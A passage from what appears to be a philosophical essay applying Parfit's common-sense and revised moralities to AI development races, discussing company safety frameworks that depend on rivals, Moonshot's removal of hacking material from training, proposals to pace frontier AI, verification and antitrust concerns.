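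Having more racers can also bring the dilemma back. If one small company among 200 starts racing, the others are unlikely to give up their restraint in response, so that company can ignore the effect of its choice on theirs. Accidental lapses also become more common. If each government has a 5% chance of racing in any round, through a mistake or a change of leader, the chance that none races in a given round is 77% with five governments but only 36% with twenty. Twenty governments that all gave up restraint at the first lapse would probably do so in the first round. They could forgive some lapses, but that would give each of them less reason to hold back.

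### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The leading American AI companies publish policies about the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all included passages that tie their precautions to what other developers do. These passages are promises or warnings about how a company will respond, so they are some evidence about whether one company's choices affect what the others do.

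Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, the company may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after it appeared. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

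OpenAI's clause would do little to deter a careless rival. In the repeated race, each government held back because the others' response would hurt its own people. If a company released a badly protected model, OpenAI would relax its own safeguards only as far as it could without adding much risk, and it would still be more careful than that company. These conditions make OpenAI's response less dangerous, but they also give other companies less reason to fear it.

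Google DeepMind's policy contains similar reasoning. When announcing a new version in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called security against model theft a "collective-action problem", because one company's precautions do much less good if other companies don't take them. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) states that its recommended security levels would be of "limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them. It also allows the company to adjust those levels for a model that is no more capable than widely available models that have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

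By April 2026, Google DeepMind's release policy also took into account what other public models could do and how well their developers had protected them (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company regards the risk added by releasing its own as probably low. It may also judge its security adequate if it matches the security of comparable models.

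This reasoning resembles Parfit's case of two people who shoot the same man at once, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Suppose two companies each have a model that could help criminals carry out a huge cyberattack. Each may release its model with weak safeguards because it expects the other to do the same. Each may be right that its own release adds little danger, but together they have created the danger. The reasoning is better when a rival has already released its model, since the later company can no longer prevent the harm by holding back. OpenAI's clause applies only in this case, and Google DeepMind refers to models that are already public.

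Anthropic's earlier policy was less restrictive on this point. In a footnote to the May 2025 version, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. A forecast was enough to trigger this clause, so two companies with the same clause could each have lowered their safeguards because they expected the other to become dangerous first.

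Anthropic made a much larger change to its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The July version of the new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

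The July version also contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that would double the speed of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits itself to |
|---|---|
| **It is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model** | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
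| **All competitors with such models, or about to have them, have strong safety measures** | To match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it does |
| **A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In the first situation, Anthropic can hold back at little risk to its position, so it doesn't need its rivals to respond. The second is closer to Parfit's R, since Anthropic would hold back because others did. But R requires restraint when *enough* others cooperate, while Anthropic's commitment requires strong evidence that *all* the relevant competitors are careful. In the five-government race, two others would be enough under R, but a government with a rule like Anthropic's would wait for all four.

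If only one competitor were careless, it could bring Anthropic's commitment to delay into force by becoming careful, but if two were careless, neither could do this alone. Anthropic has not committed to delay in a close race if even one competitor is careless, although it writes that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases that its commitments do not cover.

None of these clauses shows that a company has yet held back because another did. There is better evidence that a company has abandoned restraint because others did not hold back. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive explained the change by saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". If that was the real reason, rivals' speed led Anthropic to give up a promise of restraint. But a company that wanted to grow faster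 would have reason to give the same explanation. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That earlier warning makes the executive's explanation somewhat more credible.

The companies may also have encouraged one another to be more careful. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024, according to its *Frontier Safety*. The order suggests that Google DeepMind imitated Anthropic, but the British government had also asked AI companies to publish safety policies in 2023, so both may have been responding to the same pressure. A company can also copy the form of a rival's policy without slowing down.

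### Moonshot's restraint

The Chinese company Moonshot went beyond a written policy when it introduced its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. Kimi is an open-weight model, which means that outsiders can download it, run it on their own computers and modify it. Moonshot has little power to restrict how people use downloaded copies, so leaving out dangerous abilities beforehand matters more than it does for a model that stays on its maker's computers.

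Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody at Moonshot had set out to build a hacking model. Its hacking ability grew with further training, partly because the general training data contained security-related content and partly because some of the practice tasks concerned security. Moonshot removed such material from both, then tested how well the model could exploit recently disclosed weaknesses in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained on the material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the release version solved 81.0%.

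So Moonshot accepted a measurable loss in one ability without first getting a promise from any rival. But the loss was modest. The released model is still better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, and remains competitive at ordinary programming. It scored 65.7% on a test of practical computer tasks, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot gave up some hacking skill, which few of its customers are likely to need, and kept the skills that most of them pay for. Its choice shows that a company in the race will sometimes hold back on its own when the sacrifice is small. The choice is weaker evidence of what Moonshot would do if safety required it to fall six months behind.

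Moonshot's stated principle also depends on its rivals. The company aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and Maier reports its claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. British and American government evaluators found a similar gap when they tested the earlier Kimi K3, in results published by NIST, the American standards agency. On average, K3 completed 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5.

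Under this principle, Moonshot can release models that are better at hacking whenever the closed companies do. If the American companies held back, the limit on Moonshot's open models would stay where it was. An American company or government could therefore influence Moonshot without any agreement, as long as Moonshot kept to its principle. This would give them a reason to hold back, because widely available hacking tools might harm their own customers or citizens.

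Neither AsiaOne nor Maier reports that any rival followed Moonshot's example, but both wrote within days of the announcement, too early for most companies to have changed a model in response. Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison, with and without the dangerous material. If several did so after Moonshot and had not already planned to, that would be evidence of influence. Releasing less dangerous models would be weaker evidence, because the developers might be responding to customers, regulators or recent attacks.

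Moonshot may have been responding to its government. About a week before the announcement, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict exports of AI tools for finding weaknesses in software. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. A Chinese company about to publish its model's weights had an obvious reason to consider such rules, whatever its American rivals did.

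### Governments and simulated races

Chinese officials could support these export controls for China's own safety, without expecting anything from the United States in return. A promise to hold back if the other side does would be better evidence of influence between the two governments. In May 2025, the journalist Ross Douthat asked the American vice president, JD Vance, whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause as well. His answer shows that he feared holding back alone, which is a government's worst outcome in both a Prisoner's Dilemma and a trust dilemma. The two games differ in whether a government would want to hold back if the other did, and his answer does not show whether he would want the United States to pause if China did.

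The United States and China have accepted the same restraint in at least one narrow area. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that position for its own weapons in 2022. China may have agreed in response to the American example, or it may have wanted human control regardless. Since neither country gave up much, their agreement is weak evidence of whether either would slow its most valuable AI projects.

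Researchers can study such choices in simulations, where the players run no real risk. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* is based on a game called Intelligence Rising. Its players represent states such as the United States and China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. The game began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and was given a stricter structure in 2019. Its three lead facilitators used games played between September 2020 and July 2024 to work out what policymakers need to understand about AI over the next ten years.

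The facilitators conclude that AI can destabilise societies even before it becomes radically transformative. If so, the parties may have to respond to crises and to one another several times before anyone wins, as in the race with many rounds. The facilitators also find that power over AI's future is very unequally distributed, which suggests that the leading parties are few enough to influence one another. But these are judgments about AI in general. To find out whether one player's restraint causes another's, the facilitators would need to compare games in which a player held back with otherwise similar games in which the same player raced.

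In the laboratory experiment on falling behind, players responded to their opponents' earlier moves. They could do so because they knew what those moves were. Companies and governments often learn what their rivals have done only much later, and sometimes they may not learn it until the race is over.

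## What partial morality asks of a party whose rivals may race

A government usually has to decide how fast to build powerful AI before it knows what its rivals will do. Under common-sense morality, M, it should do what is best for its own people, given the others' choices. Under Parfit's revised morality, R, its duty also depends on how many others it expects to hold back.

### Enough others, or too few

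The table applies both moralities to the five-government race. It assumes that M's priority for one's own people is strong enough to justify racing and that nothing else in M forbids it.

| Others holding back | Own people if it restrains itself | Own people if it races | Under M | Under R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 0 | 1.5 | Race | Restrain |
| **3** | −1 | 0.5 | Race | Restrain |
| **2** | −2 | −0.5 | Race | Restrain |
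| **1** | −3 | −1.5 | Race | Race |
| **0** | −4 | −2.5 | Race | Race |

Under R, a government isn't justified in racing just because one rival does. If it expects three others to hold back and the fourth to race, it should hold back too, although its people will end up at −1 when they could have had 0.5.

With only two parties, one racing rival does end the duty, because the threshold k is at least 2. If the United States and China were the only parties, neither would have a duty under R to hold back while the other raced.

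When too few others hold back, R adds nothing to M, and a government may again put its own people first, within M's limits on endangering outsiders. M also gives it a reason to make the race less dangerous. Suppose it discovers a safety method that halves the harm each racer does. If it gives the method to its rivals and all five go on racing, each people ends up at 0 instead of −2.5, as good as if all five had stopped. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should prioritize both the safety efforts it can make alone and those that need cooperation.

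A company has less freedom to race than a government does, because its duties to shareholders are too weak to justify endangering strangers' lives. Even if its rivals race and R does not require it to slow down, the rest of M may still require it to.

### When nobody knows

Under Parfit's R2, people should contribute if they believe that enough others will. Parfit doesn't explain what they should do if they think the chance of that is, say, 40%. But he allows for uncertainty in what he calls a Risky Dilemma, where the benefits and harms are expected ones, meaning that each counts in proportion to its probability. We can extend R in the same way.

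Suppose a government thinks the other four will either all hold back or all race, and that its own choice won't affect which they do. Let *p* be the chance that they hold back. If it restrains itself, its people can expect −4(1 − *p*). If everyone raced, they would end up at −2.5. Restraint is better than universal racing when *p* is greater than 0.375. But racing is still 1.5 better than restraint at every value of *p*:

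| Chance that the other four hold back | Expected result of restraint | Expected result of racing | Result if everyone races |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | −3.2 | −1.7 | −2.5 |
| **37.5%** | −2.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| **60%** | −1.6 | −0.1 | −2.5 |

So under the extended version of R, a government should hold back once the chance exceeds 37.5%, while under M it should race even if the chance is 99%. The threshold rises with the benefit of racing. If *b* were 4 instead of 2.5, it would be 75%.

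This extension can conflict with Parfit's wording. At 40%, the government believes the others will probably race, so R2 read literally would not require restraint, but the extended version would. The reverse is true if there is a 60% chance that exactly two others will hold back and a 40% chance that none will. The government then believes there will probably be enough restrainers, but its people can expect −2.8 if it holds back, which is worse than if everyone raced. The expected result seems the better guide, because the threshold was meant to identify when people who cooperate do better for their own.

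### Which comparison is right

M and R conflict because a party following M compares restraint with racing while the others' choices stay the same, whereas a party following R compares restraint with a race that everybody joins.

M makes the right comparison for finding out how a single government's choice affects its people. If a government holds back when enough others do, its citizens can rightly complain that this has left them 1.5 worse off. The government can reply that citizens of every other restrained country could make the same complaint, and that all of them would be worse off if their governments gave in to it. This is a good reply if morality is a collective code, as Parfit believed. Otherwise the citizens can answer that the other governments were not going to give in.

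The figure of 0.375 also appeared as the amount of influence a government needs over its rivals before restraint is the better choice under M itself. The figures match because a government that compares restraint with universal racing treats its rivals as if they would all race if it did. If they really would, M and R lead to the same choice. If not, R requires the government to give up a gain it could have had for its people.

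R's comparison also needs an amendment, because some parties will hold back whatever happens. Suppose one of the five governments lacks the computer chips to race, two others choose to hold back, and the last two race. Three governments are holding back, which meets Parfit's threshold, and the peoples of the two that chose restraint end up at −2. If those two had raced, only four governments would have been racing and their peoples would have ended up at −1.5, so their joint restraint made their own peoples worse off.

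The better comparison is therefore with what would happen if every party *that could go either way* raced. Then parties that were never going to race don't count towards k. This matters for AI because very few governments are building powerful AI. If the rest counted as cooperators, enough parties would always be holding back, even if all of a leading government's real rivals were racing.

### Changing the situation or changing the people

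Parfit divides the solutions to many-person dilemmas into political ones, which change people's situation, and psychological ones, which change the people.

One political solution is to make the tempting choice impossible. Destroying the fishermen's nets would do this, though they need those nets to make a living. In an AI race, a government could stop its companies from training certain models, or one country could deny another the chips it needs. Another political solution is to change the rewards. Parfit notes that a system of rewards has to reward everyone who cooperates, whereas a penalty that deters everyone never has to be imposed. In the five-government race, a penalty of more than 1.5 would be enough if every racer were certain to receive it. The penalty would have to exceed 3 if inspectors caught only half of the racers, and 6 if they caught only a quarter.

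Parfit describes four psychological solutions that he considers moral ones.

- **Trustworthiness.** Parties that keep their word could make a joint conditional promise. This works best in small groups, because it is hard to get everyone in a large group to agree.
- **Reluctance to free-ride.** Parties that dislike taking advantage of others will do their share once they are sure that many others will. They may not need an agreement, but their reluctance does not by itself give anyone that assurance.
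- **The Kantian test.** A government could not rationally will that all governments race, since its own people would suffer, so it would hold back.
- **Sufficient altruism.** A government that cared enough about foreigners would hold back for their sake. It wouldn't have to be impartial. In the five-government race, it would only have to count its own people's welfare as worth less than about 2.7 times as much as other people's.

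The Kantian test can require more than R does. If four governments race and the fifth refuses because it could not will that all of them race, its people end up at −4. But the fifth government could also rationally will that every government hold back *if at least two others do*. With that condition, the test has the same implications as R.

Parfit thinks moral solutions are often better than political ones because nobody has to enforce them, but he also thinks situations are easier to change than people. In a well-organised democracy, it may be enough for people to understand the dilemma, since they can then vote for a political solution. The problem is greater where there is no government. Thomas Hobbes worried about this for individuals, and Parfit writes that nations should now worry about it too, giving the spread of nuclear weapons as an example. American AI companies have a government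 that could impose the same limits on all of them, but there is no government over both the United States and China that could do the same.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that the letter urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted the tools to be available if a slowdown ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

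Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories thought no company could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but companies in a trust dilemma would also fear slowing down alone. In a trust dilemma, each company would rather slow down with the others than race alone, so the tools need only assure it that the others will slow down too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would rather race alone, so the tools must also catch and deter cheating.

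Anthropic's chief executive proposed a fuller plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult.
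3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The second and third steps are closer to Parfit's joint conditional promise. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI systems behave as intended.

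Other companies responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026). In the same month, a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) called on them to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. Six companies signed a weaker agreement at the White House on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing (Basu, 2026).

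A chief executive who says that everyone should slow down has not promised to slow down. Such statements give rivals some reason to expect restraint, but a company that intended to race could make them too. A voluntary accord that leaves companies to police themselves is similarly weak because it neither makes racing impossible nor ensures that companies that race will be penalized.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced development. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that the speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government might also have the power to block training or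 releases. Amodei writes that the only way to ensure universal compliance is "to mandate it in law". Such a law would be a political solution for American companies, because it would remove some choices and attach legal penalties to others.

Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait of its own, less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants in law, and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). A company that would accept a long delay only if its rivals did too might well do this. R does not require even the short wait unless enough rivals slow down, so any duty to accept it must come from what the company already owes the people its models could harm.

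On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and for each company to prove its safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. VandeHei and Allen also report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. None of this had produced a new law by early December.

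### What inspectors could verify

Under M, the United States and China would each have a reason to sign an agreement that took effect only if both signed. The harder problem is knowing whether the other is keeping its promise. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a mutual pause could be in both states' interests and still fail for lack of a way to verify it.

One approach is to verify how each country uses its computing power. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which use so much electricity that a large data centre is hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and monitor power use. But the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. And as training methods improve, a country can make progress without adding chips. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes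 easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often imprecise.

Embedded evaluators could see some things that chip inspectors would miss, such as whether a company had cut its safety tests short. But they would also learn valuable secrets, and a government would be reluctant to admit them if it expected them to pass those secrets to a rival. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements, but each side would then have to trust the AI. Amodei welcomed a smaller step, a hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents. The hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it would reveal little about how fast either side was developing AI.

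Verification doesn't have to be perfect to change what R requires. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that the other four are holding back, which is below the threshold of 37.5%. Inspectors then examine them. The inspectors always clear a group that is holding back, but they also wrongly clear a racing group 40% of the time. If they clear this one, the chance that it is holding back rises to

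0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4),

or about 52%. Under the extended version of R, the government should now hold back. Under M this information makes no difference by itself, because racing is better for the government's people whatever the others are doing. M would favour restraint only if the others could also inspect *this* government and would respond if it raced.

### Captured rules and cartels

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped the rules for its own benefit. He argued, VandeHei and Allen report, that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if each has a single family of models, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if people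 can download and modify them. That is a reason to regulate some small models, but not necessarily under the same rules as the largest ones. A law could apply the expensive requirements only to the most capable models, which would answer much of Sacks's objection without abandoning the plan.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A leader has more to gain than a laggard from rules that slow everyone equally, so Anthropic's support is weak evidence that the rules are fair. But its support is not evidence that the rules are bad, since a good solution to a dilemma should also benefit the parties who accept it. Karpf's point is a reason to let someone other than the leading companies set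 the pace.

Competition law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit claiming that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the companies' sincerity because they are asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time.

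A company can consistently ask for both regulation and an agreement with its rivals. Regulation would be a political solution and an agreement would rely on the companies' trustworthiness, so a company that sincerely wanted a slower pace might accept either. But a company that wanted a cartel might also ask for both.

The suspicion of cartels points to a problem in R itself. Suppose two bakeries can each win customers by cutting prices, but both earn less if both cut than if neither does. If the managers owe it to their owners to earn what they can, then under M each should cut prices, and both sets of owners end up worse off. Under Parfit's R1, the managers should ideally do what is better for both sets of owners, which is to keep prices high, and their customers would pay more. Under R3, each manager should give the owners no priority, and an impartial manager would count the customers'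 loss too. R1 and R3 agree when a dilemma affects only the parties' own people, but they can conflict when cooperation harms somebody else.

R3 is the better answer. Whether companies ought to slow down together therefore depends on how doing so would affect everyone, including patients who would wait longer for new medicines and people whom a disaster would otherwise harm. This also helps distinguish safety cooperation from a cartel. An agreement to let outsiders test every dangerous model clearly benefits the public, whereas one about prices or release dates may mainly benefit the companies.

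Some cooperation may already be legal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks whether existing law can distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from other agreements or whether such cooperation needs special protection. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller describes several existing routes for joint safety work and argues that the companies have more room for it than the debate about an exemption suggests. A law that imposed the same wait on every company would avoid much of the antitrust difficulty, because the companies could obey it without agreeing among themselves.

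### Giving rivals the lead

A law that binds only American companies may solve the dilemma between them but not the one between countries. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China, whose freely downloadable models are catching up. Roussel and colleagues quote a similar objection from the American Enterprise Institute, that pausing alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

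How much a wait would set a country back depends on the length of the wait and the size of the country's lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, both countries build a new model every six months, and an American law delays each American model by 90 days. China then gains about three months with each model and draws level after two. With a 14-day delay, China would need 13 models to draw level. A government that follows M could accept the short wait at little risk to its people, but it might be able to accept the long one only if China did too.

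Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports to China while it seeks an agreement. The restrictions might preserve enough of a lead for the United States to wait without falling behind. They are also meant to make racing harder for only one side, so China may regard them as part of the race and be less willing to cooperate. But the fear of losing the lead is not an objection to R, because R does not require a country to hold back alone against its only rival.

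### Who will pay for an agreement

Someone has to bring about an agreement, and Parfit points out that this is often another dilemma of the same kind, because a solution is itself a public good. In the five-government race, an agreement by all five to hold back would raise each people from −2.5 to 0. Suppose the negotiations and inspections impose a total burden of 4. No government would bear this alone to gain 2.5 for its people, even though the five peoples together would gain 12.5. If all five shared the burden equally, each people would be 1.7 better off.

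Small groups have an advantage here. If the agreement cost only 2, any one government would do better for its people by paying the whole cost than by letting the race continue. Each would still prefer another to pay, so they might lose time waiting. thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments must lay the groundwork before they need to slow down, because it will be too late to start then.

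Parfit thinks that moral motives may be necessary at this stage. A few people willing to do more than their share can help create a political solution, which may then support itself because it is in everyone's interest to comply. The employees who signed the July letter made a small contribution of this sort, and Anthropic made a larger one when it admitted evaluators before its rivals had to. A new law would also need the support of a government whose advisers have so far opposed it. Parfit thinks such dilemmas are hardest to solve when a ruling group opposes the solution.

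### Where M and R would still differ

If the parties could communicate, inspect one another and respond quickly, M and R would usually require the same conduct. Under both, a government should seek an agreement, sign if the agreement depends on its signature, and comply if the others would soon discover a breach and respond.

M and R would differ over an agreement that was going to take effect anyway. Under M, a government whose signature was unnecessary should stay out and race, unless it thinks M already forbids free riding. Under R, it should join if enough others have. M and R would also differ over breaches that inspectors cannot detect. Suppose inspectors can monitor data centres but cannot tell whether a laboratory has shortened its tests. Under R, a government should keep the tests at full length as long as it expects enough others to do so. Under M, only its promise and its duties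 to outsiders would stop it from allowing shorter tests.

M and R would differ most near the end of a race, when a party may be about to gain a lead so large that nobody can respond. M's priority for the party's own people would then favour a final dash if winning was worth the danger to them. Under R, the party should still hold back if it expects enough of the others to do the same.
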